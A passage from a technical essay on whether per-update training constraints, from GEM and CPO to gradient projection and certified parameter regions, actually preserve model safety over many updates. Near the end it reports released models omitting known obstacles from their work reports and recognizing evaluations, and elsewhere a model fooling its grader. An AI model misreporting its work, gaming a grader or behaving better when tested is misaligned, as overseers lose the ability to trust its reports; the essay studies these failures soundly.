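Replacing the stated rule with the one GEM uses matters when each comparison allows some slack. In the digit experiments, the 19 tasks after the first took 1,900 updates. A slack of 0.0001 per comparison could add up to 0.19 under the rule GEM uses, where it accumulates with every update, but only 0.0019 under the stated rule, where it accumulates once per task.

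GEM could have kept its stated baseline without storing old networks. All it needs for each old task k is one number, Bₖ, the loss on the stored examples when the previous task ended. To first order, the rule would then be

η⟨g̃, gₖ⟩ ≥ Lₖ(θ) − Bₖ

In the earlier example, GEM changed the update (2, 1) to (1.5, 1.5) to avoid raising an old loss with gradient (−1, 1). If that loss is already 0.05 above its baseline and the learning rate is 0.1, the new rule changes the update to (1.25, 1.75), which, to first order, returns the loss to its baseline. If the loss is 0.1 below its baseline, the rule accepts the original update.

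In the circle example, the loss under the moving baseline climbs from 0.5 to 15.5 in 3,000 steps of length 0.1. With the fixed baseline, the loss stays at 0.505 however long training lasts, because every step must first cancel the previous overshoot of 0.005.

### CPO's two guarantees

CPO's cost constraint works the same way. The algorithm compares each new policy's measured cost with the original limit d, not with the previous policy's cost, so if one update overshoots d, the next has to bring the cost back down.

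Achiam and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for the return than for the cost, because they compare the return with the previous policy's and the cost with a fixed limit. Take a discount factor of 0.9, a trust region of 0.01, rewards and costs between 0 and 1, and a largest average advantage of 0.01 for both. The theorem then allows the cost to exceed its limit by up to 0.127, however many updates there are. It allows the return to fall by up to 0.127 at every update, so after 79 updates the total permitted loss exceeds 10, the highest possible return.

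### A chain of trust regions

A cap on the distance between neighboring policies doesn't keep the last policy close to the first. *MMLA* (2026), a proposal for systems that keep learning after deployment, gives the bound for a single state. Pinsker's inequality limits the total variation distance between two policies to √(KL/2), and the distances add up:

TV(π_T, π₀) ≤ √(κ₁/2) + √(κ₂/2) + … + √(κ_T/2)

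where κₜ is the KL divergence allowed at update t. At 0.01 per update, each term is about 0.071, so the sum passes 1 after 15 updates. Total variation can never exceed 1, so from then on the bound rules out nothing.

The policy can move that far. Suppose a model initially complies with a dangerous request 1% of the time and refuses otherwise. Each update raises the probability of complying as far as a KL divergence of 0.01 from the previous policy allows.

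| Updates | Probability of complying | Total variation from the start | Bound from the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 18% | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 50% | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| 15 | 83% | 0.82 | 1.06 |

Updates rarely all push in one direction by the full amount. A reward that consistently favors complying could produce something close to it, though.

### Staying close to one reference model

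A cap of 0.01 on the divergence from one stored model would keep the total variation below 0.071 after any number of updates. Developers of language models more often use a penalty, maximizing

E[R] − β D(π‖π_ref)

where π_ref is the reference model. If the reward R lies between 0 and 1, the best policy can diverge from the reference by at most 1/β, since otherwise the reference itself would score higher. With β = 0.001, that limit is 1,000, far too high to guarantee anything about behavior.

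The reference doesn't always stay fixed, either. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports a training run with β = 0.001 that replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) also reports resetting the reference periodically, because the penalty came to dominate training and the updates shrank.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calculate what resets do to the optimum. The best policy under the penalty is proportional to

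π_ref(a) exp(R(a)/β)

If that policy becomes the next reference, the exponent doubles. After i rounds, the optimum is the same as after one round with the original reference and a penalty of β/i. Suppose the original reference gives a harmful reply 1% of the time, the reward is 1 for that reply and 0 for any other, and β is 0.5. The optimal probability of the harmful reply is 7% after one round, 36% after two and 80% after three.

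Resets can still improve training. On a summarization task, they raised the win rate of a one-billion-parameter model from 62.2% to 78.1%, and they helped three of the four models tested. Lowering β without resets didn't match this gain, so the gain didn't come only from a looser constraint. On a second dataset, resets beat the fixed reference for only one of three model sizes.

The same experiments show why developers might want a fixed reference. When a small language model graded answers to school math problems, training without a penalty for moving away from the initial model cut a model's true accuracy from 37.5% to 1.9%, because the model learned to fool the grader. With the penalty, accuracy rose to 55.5%. But when a reliable rule graded the answers, the penalty lowered a smaller model's final accuracy from 52.1% to 44.2%.

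Distance from the starting model can also help predict forgetting. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) measured the KL divergence between fine-tuned models and their base model on the new task. This divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image experiment and 71% in language models. Reinforcement learning kept older skills nearly unchanged even without an explicit penalty, so the worst-case chain above poorly predicts ordinary training. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker relationship, with a correlation of 0.52, and some models that moved further forgot less.

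### When a strict rule blocks a better model

Forbidding every increase in an old task's loss can also keep training from reaching a better model. Suppose the old loss was 0.30 when a new task began and has since fallen to 0.20, but must rise temporarily to 0.25 before training can reach a model that is better at both tasks. A strict rule that compares each step with the last would block that rise, whereas a fixed limit of 0.30 would allow it. At the start of the new task, however, the old loss is already at 0.30, so the developer would have to set the limit slightly higher to allow any temporary rise.

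Such rises are normal in training at the edge of stability, as *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) notes. In *Don't be so Monotone*, Galli, Rauhut and Schmidt (2023) tested a line search that tolerates them. It compares the new loss with a weighted average of earlier values, whereas the strict rule shortens each step until the loss falls below its latest value. The looser rule permits longer steps and trained faster in their experiments, and they prove that it has the same convergence rates as the strict rule.

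With exact losses, this average also guarantees that the loss never exceeds its starting value in the long run. Every accepted loss is below the current average, so the average can only fall. For example, if the loss starts at 0.50 and falls to 0.30, an equally weighted average lets it rise to almost 0.40 on the next step, but no later step can take it above 0.50. This argument fails with mini-batches because each batch has a different loss.

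A strict rule would block training more often if ridges of higher loss separated good models. Research on mode connectivity suggests that they often don't. In *Linear Mode Connectivity in Multitask and Continual Learning*, Mirzadeh, Farajtabar and colleagues (2020) trained a network on one task, then trained one copy on a second task alone and another on both tasks. The first task's loss stayed low along the straight line between the original network's weights and those of the copy trained on both tasks, but rose along the line to the copy trained on the second task alone. They found such low-loss lines over sequences of 20 tasks when the models shared a starting point and the tasks had some structure in common. *Rehearsal revealed* (2021) found that training with a limited replay memory also keeps the model in the first task's low-loss region.

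Mirzadeh and colleagues' results also show that the choice of fixed baseline matters. After five tasks, the model trained on one task at a time was closer to the first-task model in parameter space than the jointly trained model was, but it had forgotten more. A limit on parameter distance would therefore have favored the model that forgot more. Their method keeps the loss low at several points on the lines connecting the current model to stored earlier models, and it outperformed several established methods.

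Models trained from different starting points are harder to connect. A straight line between them often crosses a high loss barrier, as *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) notes, but a curved path may avoid it. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) connects pairs of networks trained on modular addition by paths on which the loss stays below 0.0015. But *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) shows that in narrow networks, different optimizers can reach solutions with no low-loss path between them.

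These findings support a fixed limit with a small allowance more than they support a strict rule. A path can stay below 0.0015 and still rise and fall many times, and a strict rule would stop it at the first rise. The search methods are also given both ends of the path, while training has only the starting point. *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* used mode connectivity to argue that a route without temporary forgetting probably exists, but adding GEM's projection to replay didn't reliably find one.

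### The three families compared

The table gives worst-case errors for exact gradients and advantages, so sampling noise would add to the error in every row. For GEM, s is the step length and β is the largest curvature of the old loss. For the other methods, δ is the size of the trust region, and ε and ε_C are the largest average advantages for return and cost. The CPO rows assume that every update has a feasible solution.

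| Method and protected quantity | Baseline | Slack in one update | Worst case after n updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEM, loss on each old task | Model one update earlier | βs²/2 | Grows in proportion to n |
| TRPO, return | Previous policy | √(2δ)γε/(1 − γ)² | Grows in proportion to n |
| CPO, return | Previous policy | √(2δ)γε/(1 − γ)² | Grows in proportion to n |
| CPO, cost | Fixed limit d | √(2δ)γε_C/(1 − γ)² above d | Same for every n |

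## Whether a protected loss protects behavior

Suppose a developer has dealt with curvature, noise and accumulation, so the loss on the reference data never rises above its starting value. The inductive argument then holds, and the final model is at least as good as the first on those data. But the developer wanted a broader guarantee, that the model will behave well on the inputs it receives later.

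### How well stored examples represent a task

GEM protects the loss only on the examples it stores, so performance on the rest of the old task can get worse. For example, a small model might have the output ap + bq, where p and q are the inputs and a and b are the parameters. The old task contains two kinds of examples, with inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the correct output is 1 for both. The model starts with a = 1 and b = 0, so it gets both right. If the memory contains only the first kind, new training can raise b to 1, in steps of any length, while the stored loss stays at zero. The output for the second kind then goes from 1 to 2.

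A larger memory leaves fewer such gaps. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato varied the memory size on their 20 photograph tasks from CIFAR-100 and also tested iCaRL, which classifies an image by comparing it with stored examples. The table gives final average accuracy.

| Stored examples | Examples per task | GEM | iCaRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 48.7% | 43.6% |
| 1,280 | 64 | 57.9% | 49.4% |
| 2,560 | 128 | 63.3% | 50.0% |
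| 5,120 | 256 | 65.4% | 50.8% |

GEM's final accuracy rose 16.7 points as its memory grew, but the last doubling of memory added only 2.1 points, compared with 5.4 for the one before. Even the largest memory held only about a tenth of the training images. Final accuracy also depends on how well the network first learned each task, so reduced forgetting may not explain the whole gain.

With ten examples per task, the memory holds about two images from each of the task's five classes. GEM keeps the last examples from each task and does not select them for variety. If the images arrive in random order, there is a 48% chance that at least one class is missing from the memory.

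GEM risks overfitting to its memory even when the memory covers every class. It takes all its corrections from the same few images, and a network with a million parameters can keep classifying those images correctly by relying on incidental details, such as a patch of background. The loss on the stored images then stays low while accuracy on other images falls. This would explain why Chaudhry and colleagues saw GEM's accuracy drop more on test images than on stored ones.

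The usual margin of error doesn't account for overfitting to the stored examples. If a model were trained without them, testing it on 256 of them would estimate its accuracy to within about 6 points, 95% of the time. But GEM uses the stored examples to correct thousands of updates, so they are no longer an independent test, and a fair estimate requires examples that never influenced training.

Rare inputs are a problem even without overfitting. If one in 1,000 later inputs is of a certain kind, a random sample of 200 reference examples has an 82% chance of containing none of that kind. A sample of 1,000 still has a 37% chance.

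### When later inputs differ from the reference data

The reference data may represent past inputs perfectly and still represent future ones poorly. Suppose 1% of a model's reference questions are medical, and the model initially has a 5% error rate on both medical and other questions. Training then lowers the error rate on the other questions to 4% but raises it on medical questions to 60%. The average error rate on the reference data improves from 5% to 4.6%. If a hospital adopts the model and 30% of its questions are medical, the error rate there will be 21%. In reinforcement learning, a new policy can itself shift the distribution of inputs, because its actions affect which states it visits.

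This problem is hard to avoid in language models because no reference set can cover everything they do. Orthogonal Gradient Projection for Safety Alignment (OGPSA), a method from Sun and colleagues, protects two losses during safety training, one on 200 examples of helpful answers and one on 200 examples of truthful answers. It removes the component of each safety update that lies in the plane spanned by the gradients of those two losses.

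Two chat models were trained on 10,000 safety examples in two stages. The first stage, supervised fine-tuning, taught the models to imitate refusals. The second, direct preference optimization (DPO), taught them to prefer refusals over unsafe answers. At the reported batch size of 128, the first stage takes about 235 updates and the second about 78. The table shows scores on six benchmarks of general ability, none of which supplied the reference data.

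| Benchmark | Llama3.1-8B: start | No projection | OGPSA | Qwen2.5-7B: start | No projection | OGPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 67.3 | 43.3 | 57.7 | 64.3 | 51.9 | 64.0 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 71.1 | 69.0 | 70.0 | 73.5 | 72.1 | 70.6 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 1.9 | 0.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 22.9 | 26.9 | 28.0 | 34.2 | 31.0 | 31.3 |
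| HHH (helpfulness and honesty) | 86.6 | 84.5 | 85.0 | 88.8 | 88.4 | 89.0 |
| AdvGLUE (altered language tasks) | 46.3 | 34.5 | 43.7 | 77.6 | 66.9 | 72.4 |

OGPSA beat unprotected training in eleven of the twelve comparisons, so protecting 400 reference examples helped preserve performance well beyond those examples. But nine of the twelve scores still ended below their starting values, and Llama's instruction following fell by nearly ten points. On MMLU, Qwen did worse with projection than without it. We can't tell from these scores whether the reference losses also rose or stayed flat. Sun and colleagues warn that their result "should not be read as a global guarantee" that the model will keep all its abilities, and that users could mistake better general performance for comprehensive safety.

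Their safety tests also don't show whether the models became too cautious. Three of the four measure how often the model refuses, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on them. One of the three, XSTest, includes harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, but Sun and colleagues used only its unsafe requests.

A developer cannot easily predict which reference data will protect a desired behavior. In the supervised stage, unprotected training lowered Qwen's SimpleQA score from 3.3 to 0.8. Protecting only the helpfulness loss raised it to 1.2, while protecting only the truthfulness loss raised it to 3.7. The score was still 3.4 when Sun and colleagues replaced all the reference data with 200 school math problems. The math and truthfulness examples both pair questions with definite answers, as SimpleQA does, and this may matter more than the topic.

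Adding more examples of the same kind made little difference. Qwen's IFEval scores were 61.2, 64.3, 61.9 and 63.4 with 50, 100, 150 and 200 examples per reference loss in the DPO stage alone. The variety of the reference data seems to have mattered more than the number of examples, whereas GEM gained a lot from a larger memory.

### Averages and negative flips

A model can satisfy a constraint on its average loss while getting worse on some reference examples. Suppose the reference data consist of 1,000 dangerous requests, and the protected loss is the average negative log-probability of refusing. The model initially refuses each request with probability 0.90. Training then changes the probabilities as follows.

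| Requests | Probability of refusing, before | Probability of refusing, after |
|---|---|---|
| 950 on various topics | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 50 on one topic | 0.90 | 0.15 |

The average loss falls from 0.105 to 0.104, and the expected number of refusals rises from 900 to 948. The model will usually give a dangerous answer to anyone who asks about the neglected topic, even though it looks safer by both measures.

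A negative flip is a case that the old model handled correctly and the new one gets wrong. If the model in this example always chose the more likely option, refusing or complying, the update would cause 50 negative flips.

The average does limit how many requests can flip. Since a request with a refusal probability of one half or less has a loss of at least 0.69, an average of 0.105 allows at most 152 such requests in 1,000. Ruling out even one would require an average below 0.0007, which corresponds to refusing a typical request with a probability above 99.9%.

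Benchmark scores have the same weakness. If accuracy goes from A to B, then

share of negative flips − share of positive flips = A − B

where a positive flip is a case that goes from wrong to right. The two scores reveal only the difference. In one experiment described below, a model's accuracy on a set of math problems went from 81.65% to 81.96%. The model may have kept every correct answer, or it may have started getting up to 18% of all the problems wrong while getting slightly more others right. Only a comparison of individual answers would tell.

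An average can also hide a decline in a whole category. When Sun and colleagues trained Llama with DPO without projection, its average over four safety benchmarks rose from 62.7 to 72.9, but its refusal rate for requests involving stereotypes fell from 90% to 70%. OGPSA raised that rate to 76%, still well below the original 90%. This is unsurprising because neither of OGPSA's reference losses covered such refusals.

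One remedy is to give each category its own constraint, as GEM does for tasks. Sun and colleagues tested a small version of this on Qwen. The IFEval score after DPO was 61.0 when the helpfulness and truthfulness data were combined into one average loss, and 63.4 when each had its own constraint. Separate constraints can't prevent flips within a category, though, and a constraint for every example would leave little room for learning.

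### Different behavior at the same loss

Even a separate constraint for every reference example would not fully protect behavior, because a loss usually depends on the probability of one stored response. A model can refuse a dangerous request in many ways, and the loss ignores how the remaining probability is divided between other refusals and compliance.

| Response | Probability before | Probability after |
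|---|---|---|
| The stored refusal | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Many other refusals, combined | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| One harmful answer | 0.20 | 0.50 |

The loss is −ln 0.40, or 0.92, in both columns, but the harmful answer has become two and a half times as likely and is now the most probable response. A system that always picks the most probable response would switch from refusing to complying without any change in the protected loss.

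Long responses make this problem worse because developers usually average the loss over tokens, even though some tokens matter far more than others. Suppose a stored refusal has 100 tokens and the first one determines whether the model refuses. Before training, the first token has a probability of 0.90 and each of the others has a probability of 0.95. Training lowers the first to 0.12 and raises the others to 0.97. The average loss per token falls slightly, from 0.0518 to 0.0514, but the chance that the model starts to refuse falls from 90% to 12%.

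A low enough loss would rule this out. If the total loss on a stored response is ℓ, the model gives that exact response with probability e^(−ℓ). A total loss of 0.05 means a 95% chance of the stored refusal. But an average loss of 0.05 per token over 100 tokens gives a total of 5, which means only a 0.7% chance. The loss doesn't measure which responses the model gives the rest of the time.

### Protecting outputs instead of a loss

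Keeping the network's outputs fixed on the reference inputs would close this gap, because it would preserve the probability of every response to them. In *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) attempt this with a method called NSPO. Like GPM, it aims to keep each layer's outputs the same for the inputs that the layer receives when the network processes the reference inputs.

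NSPO finds the permitted directions by collecting these inputs as the columns of a matrix K and keeping the eigenvectors of KKᵀ with an eigenvalue of zero. In practice hardly any eigenvalue is exactly zero, so Niu and colleagues keep every eigenvector with an eigenvalue below 0.0005. The outputs can therefore change slightly, even on the reference inputs.

They protected 1,000 examples of general instructions, math and code while training two chat models to be safer. They used a single stage of reinforcement learning with one pass over 11,000 prompts, and another language model judged whether each response was safe. On the HarmBench benchmark, the share of harmful requests that drew a harmful response fell from 7.5% to 0.2% for Llama3-8B and from 13.8% to 0.5% for Qwen2.5-7B.

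Niu and colleagues then tested general ability on seven benchmarks. The reference data drew on the same sources as two of them, AlpacaEval and GSM8K, so the other five are a better test of whether protection extends to new material. None of Qwen's scores fell by more than 0.04 points, and its GSM8K score rose from 81.65% to 81.96%, as mentioned above. Llama's scores on the other five benchmarks fell by at most 0.7 points. Its largest drop, from 96.2% to 93.2%, was on AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers to general instructions with those of an older model. Poor coverage probably doesn't explain that drop, since the reference data drew on AlpacaEval's sources.

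These are the best results of any projection method for language models discussed here, but they come from one short stage of training. As Niu and colleagues increased the number of reference examples from 500 to 2,000, general ability improved but safety got worse, because each added example leaves safety training fewer directions to use. Reference data from a single subject preserved general ability less well than a mixture of all three subjects.

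Niu and colleagues also compared NSPO with a penalty on divergence from the original model. Without either safeguard, safety training considerably damaged general ability. The penalty limited that damage but lost much of the safety gain, whereas NSPO kept most of the general ability and most of the safety gain. NSPO moved the parameters further than the other methods did, but the model's internal signals on general prompts changed less than in unprotected training. How far the parameters move is therefore a poor measure of how much behavior changes.

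Protecting layer inputs doesn't always work better than protecting losses. Sun and colleagues compared the two approaches in the supervised stage of Qwen's safety training. With GPM, which protects layer inputs, Qwen scored 1.1 on SimpleQA and 61.9 on IFEval. With OGPSA, which protects losses, it scored 3.6 and 63.0.

### Protecting safety during later fine-tuning

Developers also need the reverse, to keep a safe model safe while it learns something else. This is harder to specify, because safety covers many kinds of requests and a single harmful answer can matter. SafeAnchor, which recomputes its sensitive directions after each subject, has the longest test over successive stages, but the model still lost some safety over three subjects despite the method's additional safeguards. In Springer and colleagues' experiments, ordinary math data weakened a model's refusals, so the protection can't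 be limited to training data that look dangerous.

Other methods use the weights themselves to decide what to protect. Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *CSULoRA*, start from the difference between a model's weights after and before alignment training,

V = W_aligned − W_base

and treat the main directions of V as directions that matter for safety. They correct a trained adapter once, at the end, instead of testing each update. The method leaves the part of the adapter that lies within these directions unchanged and shrinks the other parts according to their size. If 10% of the adapter's squared length lies fully within the directions and 90% fully outside, the outside part shrinks to a seventh of its length.

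They fine-tuned two chat models on 19,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 unsafe examples, for about 3,750 updates. The table shows the share of harmful AdvBench requests that the models did not refuse, followed by the average IFEval score. SafeLoRA, an older method, projects selected adapter layers onto directions also derived from V.

| | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 2.7% / 73.6 | 2.5% / 76.5 |
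| Ordinary fine-tuning | 60.6% / 83.0 | 48.9% / 84.4 |
| SafeLoRA | 62.1% / 80.9 | 4.0% / 85.1 |
| CSULoRA | 1.7% / 79.2 | 1.4% / 85.8 |

SafeLoRA restored nearly all of Gemma's refusals but none of Llama's. Its default setting determines which layers it corrects, and choosing that setting separately for each model might have worked better. A developer who tested it only on Gemma would not have seen that it failed on Llama.

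CSULoRA worked on both models, but its rule can let through updates that undo safety training. The update −V, for example, would turn the aligned model back into the base model and undo all of its safety training. Because −V lies almost entirely within the protected directions, CSULoRA would leave it nearly intact. An adapter is too small to contain all of −V, but it could contain the largest components. The experiments suggest that this particular fine-tuning didn't damage safety in that way, but the rule doesn't exclude such damage. V also includes everything else the model learned in alignment training, such as how to hold a conversation, so its main directions may not be the ones that matter most for safety.

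Marchenko Breneur and colleagues measured safety roughly, by searching each response for common refusal phrases. This method counts a refusal in unusual words as a failure, and an apology followed by the dangerous information as a success.

### A regression between two releases

In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that both performed about as well as their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most alignment evaluations, but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* traces this finding to two tests, in which the obstacles were problems such as a missing file. The models also took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks.

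This comparison shows that a release can hold steady or improve on most measures and still get worse at something users depend on, though it didn't test gradient projection or any other constraint on single updates. Someone who asks an agent to analyze a set of files needs to know if one of them was missing. An average over all the alignment tests could easily have hidden the decline, and OpenAI found it because some tests measured that specific behavior. OpenAI has since added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduce the omissions.

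Behavior may also worsen while scores stay steady. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, expects evaluations to become more misleading over time and argues that similar scores therefore indicate a decline. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, showed more signs than its predecessor of recognizing when it was being evaluated. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, a protected loss measured on recognizable tests can stay flat while behavior in ordinary use gets worse.

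## Constructions whose guarantees do compose

CPO's cost errors don't accumulate because it holds every policy to the same fixed limit. Several methods build a full long-run guarantee on this idea. Let S be a fixed set of models that all meet the developer's requirement. If training starts in S and every update ends in S, then every model meets the requirement, however many updates training takes. The developer needs S to be large enough to allow new learning, and needs good evidence that every model in S meets the requirement.

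### Certifying a region of parameters

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, compute such a set before new training begins. They look for the largest connected region around the current parameters in which every θ′ satisfies

E[φ(θ′, x, y)] ≤ δ

where φ measures failure on the old task, such as the error rate, and δ is the limit. Searching over every possible shape is intractable, so they mainly use boxes, which give each parameter its own permitted range. After each update, the algorithm moves any parameter that has left its range back to the nearest end.

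Suppose a classifier with weights (2, −1) gives the inputs (1, 1) and (3, 1) scores of 1 and 5, and a positive score is correct for both. If each weight moves by at most r, the first score changes by at most 2r and the second by at most 4r, so both stay positive as long as r is below 0.5. Further training can therefore run for any number of steps on any data and still classify both inputs correctly, provided it keeps each weight within 0.49 of its original value. This limit also excludes many good models, such as the one with weights (10, −1), which classifies both inputs correctly.

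For a neural network, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use interval bound propagation, which calculates the range of values each layer could produce for any parameters in the box, then uses those ranges to calculate the next layer's. This takes at most four times the computation of an ordinary pass through the network. The calculated range may be wider than the true one but never narrower, so a box that passes the check is safe on the tested examples.

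This avoids several of GEM's problems. The certificate covers the whole box, so curvature and step length don't matter. Clipping comes after the optimizer's step, so momentum can't carry the model out of the box.

A finite sample still introduces some error, but one test covers every model in the box, because the certificate counts the worst result that any of them could produce on each example. For error rates measured on N held-out examples, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of

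√(ln(1/β) / (2N))

at a confidence of 1 − β. With 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, that is 3.9 percentage points, however many models training passes through. The developer must not have used the same examples to choose the box.

### What the box costs

The guarantee can severely limit further learning. In one experiment, a small network learned to recognize two digits, then two more, and had to tell all four apart. The table gives its accuracy on the new pair.

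| How the researchers chose the box | Accuracy on new digits |
|---|---|
| Largest volume | 20% |
| Largest volume after freezing the 5% of weights most important to the old digits | 39% |
| Largest volume after freezing 82.5% of weights, chosen using examples of the new digits | 73% |

Guessing among four digits would be right 25% of the time. Volume is a poor guide because a box can be very large just because it allows wide ranges for weights that hardly affect the output. The best result required data from the future task, which a developer may not have.

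Depth is another obstacle. Suppose a hidden value lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and reaches the output along two paths, one adding it and one subtracting it. The contributions always cancel, but interval arithmetic treats them as independent and gives a range of −0.2 to 0.2. Such errors grow from layer to layer, so the early layers of a deep network may have almost no freedom to change.

This limits how large a model the method can usefully certify. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues certified all the weights of a network with two small convolutional layers. For photographs, they trained only a classifier on top of a frozen ResNet18. For language, they trained a single linear layer on frozen outputs from larger models to classify hate speech and review sentiment. These layers kept a useful guaranteed accuracy on the old task, sometimes with little or no loss on the new one, but certifying one layer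 falls far short of certifying the fine-tuning of a whole language model.

With several old tasks, the model must stay in the intersection of their boxes, which can only shrink as tasks accumulate. Using stored examples, the developer can compute a new box around the current model while keeping the original error limits. Each new box needs its own statistical check. The paper's version uses 200 examples per task, which gives a 95% margin of 8.7 points.

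### Certified policies

*SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) applies the same approach to reinforcement learning. The developer supplies a rule that labels an action unsafe if it could lead directly to an unsafe state. The algorithm lists all the states in which some action is unsafe, then finds a box of parameters for which the policy's most probable action is safe in every one of them. Because the list doesn't depend on which states the policy visits, the guarantee still holds when an updated policy within the box reaches states that earlier policies didn't.

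The algorithm certifies this by putting a lower bound on the total probability of the safe actions. If a state has M safe actions and their total probability exceeds M/(M + 1), then at least one of them has a probability above 1/(M + 1). The unsafe actions together have a probability below 1/(M + 1), so the most probable action must be safe. With two safe actions, the threshold is two-thirds.

The proof assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, that every listed state has a safe action, and that the original policy already exceeds the threshold. It also assumes that the deployed system always takes its most probable action. At the two-thirds threshold, a system that sampled its actions could choose an unsafe one almost a third of the time.

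In Frozen Lake, a simulated robot crosses a grid while avoiding holes, and the holes are in different places in the new task. The policies were networks with two hidden layers of 64 units.

| Grid and method | Dangerous states handled safely, old task | Safe episodes, old task | Success, new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4, no protection | 53% | 0% | 100% |
| 4×4, EWC | 67% | 30% | 100% |
| 4×4, SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 100% |
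| 8×8, no protection | 49% | 0% | 100% |
| 8×8, EWC | 79% | 12% | 100% |
| 8×8, SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 88% |

SafeAdapt's guarantee held, though the agent learned the new task somewhat less well on the larger grid. The certificate covers only safety. In a second game, a network with two hidden layers of 256 units had to collect good apples and avoid poisoned ones. Every old-task episode stayed safe, but the reward on the old task fell from 1.96 to 0.91, the same as without protection. Each experiment involved only one new task, so the tests don't show how quickly the region shrinks over a longer sequence of tasks.

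In *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual RL via Certified Alignment*, Anisimov, Wicker and Belardinelli present a related method, CertAlign, which restricts updates to a region in which every policy provably keeps its behavior on the original task. They tested it in Frozen Lake and in Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task whose states can't all be listed because its positions and speeds are continuous. Of the methods they tested, only CertAlign preserved the original behavior both provably and in practice, and its policies could still learn something new.

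### Induction from rollouts

Cao and Borrelli (2025), in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection*, don't compute a whole safe region in advance. Their method, SCPO, fixes a requirement g(θ) ≤ 0 and certifies one step at a time. If the curvature of g is at most L, then a step Δ is safe whenever

g(θ) + ⟨∇g(θ), Δ⟩ + (L/2)‖Δ‖² ≤ 0

This is the curvature bound behind the safe step size, with a fixed limit of zero on the right-hand side. If the first model is safe and every step satisfies the condition, then by induction all later models are safe. An unused margin may shrink, but no error carries over from one step to the next.

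SCPO doesn't need the gradient of g. It runs the system with several candidate updates, measures g for each, and looks for the safe combination closest to the update that training proposed. Suppose there is one candidate, of length 1, which would change g from −0.5 to 0.3, and L is 0.4. A share c of that step is certainly safe if

−0.5 + 0.8c + 0.2(c² + c) ≤ 0

so SCPO takes about 46% of it. A straight line between the two measurements would have allowed 62.5%. The extra caution covers curvature both along the step and in the estimate of the slope.

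The proof requires a valid L, but SCPO starts with an estimate that Cao and Borrelli describe as optimistic and raises it only when measurements contradict it, so a step can be unsafe before the algorithm corrects L. In their control task, g is also a maximum over many states, and a maximum can have kinks where no finite L is valid. Giving each state its own constraint would avoid this problem.

The two experiments are small. In one, a network fitted a wavy curve while keeping its output between −1.4 and 1.4, checked at 64 points. In the other, a network imitated a malicious expert steering a system with two state variables, checked on a 50×50 grid. SCPO fitted the curve up to the limit and learned from the expert without losing stability. Neither check covers the gaps between points, and checking a system with ten state variables at the same resolution as the 50×50 grid would take about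 10¹⁷ points. Cao and Borrelli name conservatism as the main limitation, because projection can block a harmful direction but doesn't find a better one.

### Keeping the old model unless the new one passes

A developer who can't prove anything about the parameters can still test each finished candidate. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) presents an algorithm that lets the user choose a minimum performance and an error rate δ. The algorithm uses a fifth of the data to find one promising policy and the rest to test it. It adopts the policy only if a lower confidence bound on the policy's performance exceeds the minimum, and otherwise reports that it found no solution. The probability of adopting a policy below the minimum is at most δ.

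The test takes episodes gathered with older policies and multiplies each episode's return by the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the policy that produced it. This requires no assumptions about the size or shape of the network, but the ratios become unmanageable in long episodes. If the new policy makes each of 100 recorded actions 10% more likely, the episode's return is multiplied by almost 14,000.

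In Mountain Car, a simple driving simulation, the strictest version of the test never changed the policy with 50 episodes but found improvements with 900. The test also assumes that the environment stays the same, since old episodes can't be used to predict how a new environment will respond.

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues extended this approach to requirements other than performance in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019). They call an algorithm Seldonian if

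P(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

where a(D) is the model that algorithm a produces from data D, and the user defines g to measure undesirable behavior. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, an ordinary algorithm often recommended insulin policies that made low blood sugar more common, even though its reward penalized low blood sugar. The Seldonian version never did so in 200 trials, and it could improve the policy with one to five months of data.

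### One error budget for all updates

Each of these guarantees covers one decision. If each of 1,000 harmful candidates has a 5% chance of passing, about 50 will pass. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes exceeds one half after 14 tests. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh originally wrote that the chance of ever accepting a bad policy over k rounds was at most 2δ. Thomas (2017) corrected the limit to kδ in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*. At δ = 5%, that limit reaches 100% after 20 rounds.

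To keep the total error below α, the developer can allow an error of

αₖ = α / (k(k + 1))

in test k. Since 1/(k(k + 1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), nearly everything cancels in the sum, and the errors never add up to more than α. The developer doesn't need to know in advance how many tests there will be.

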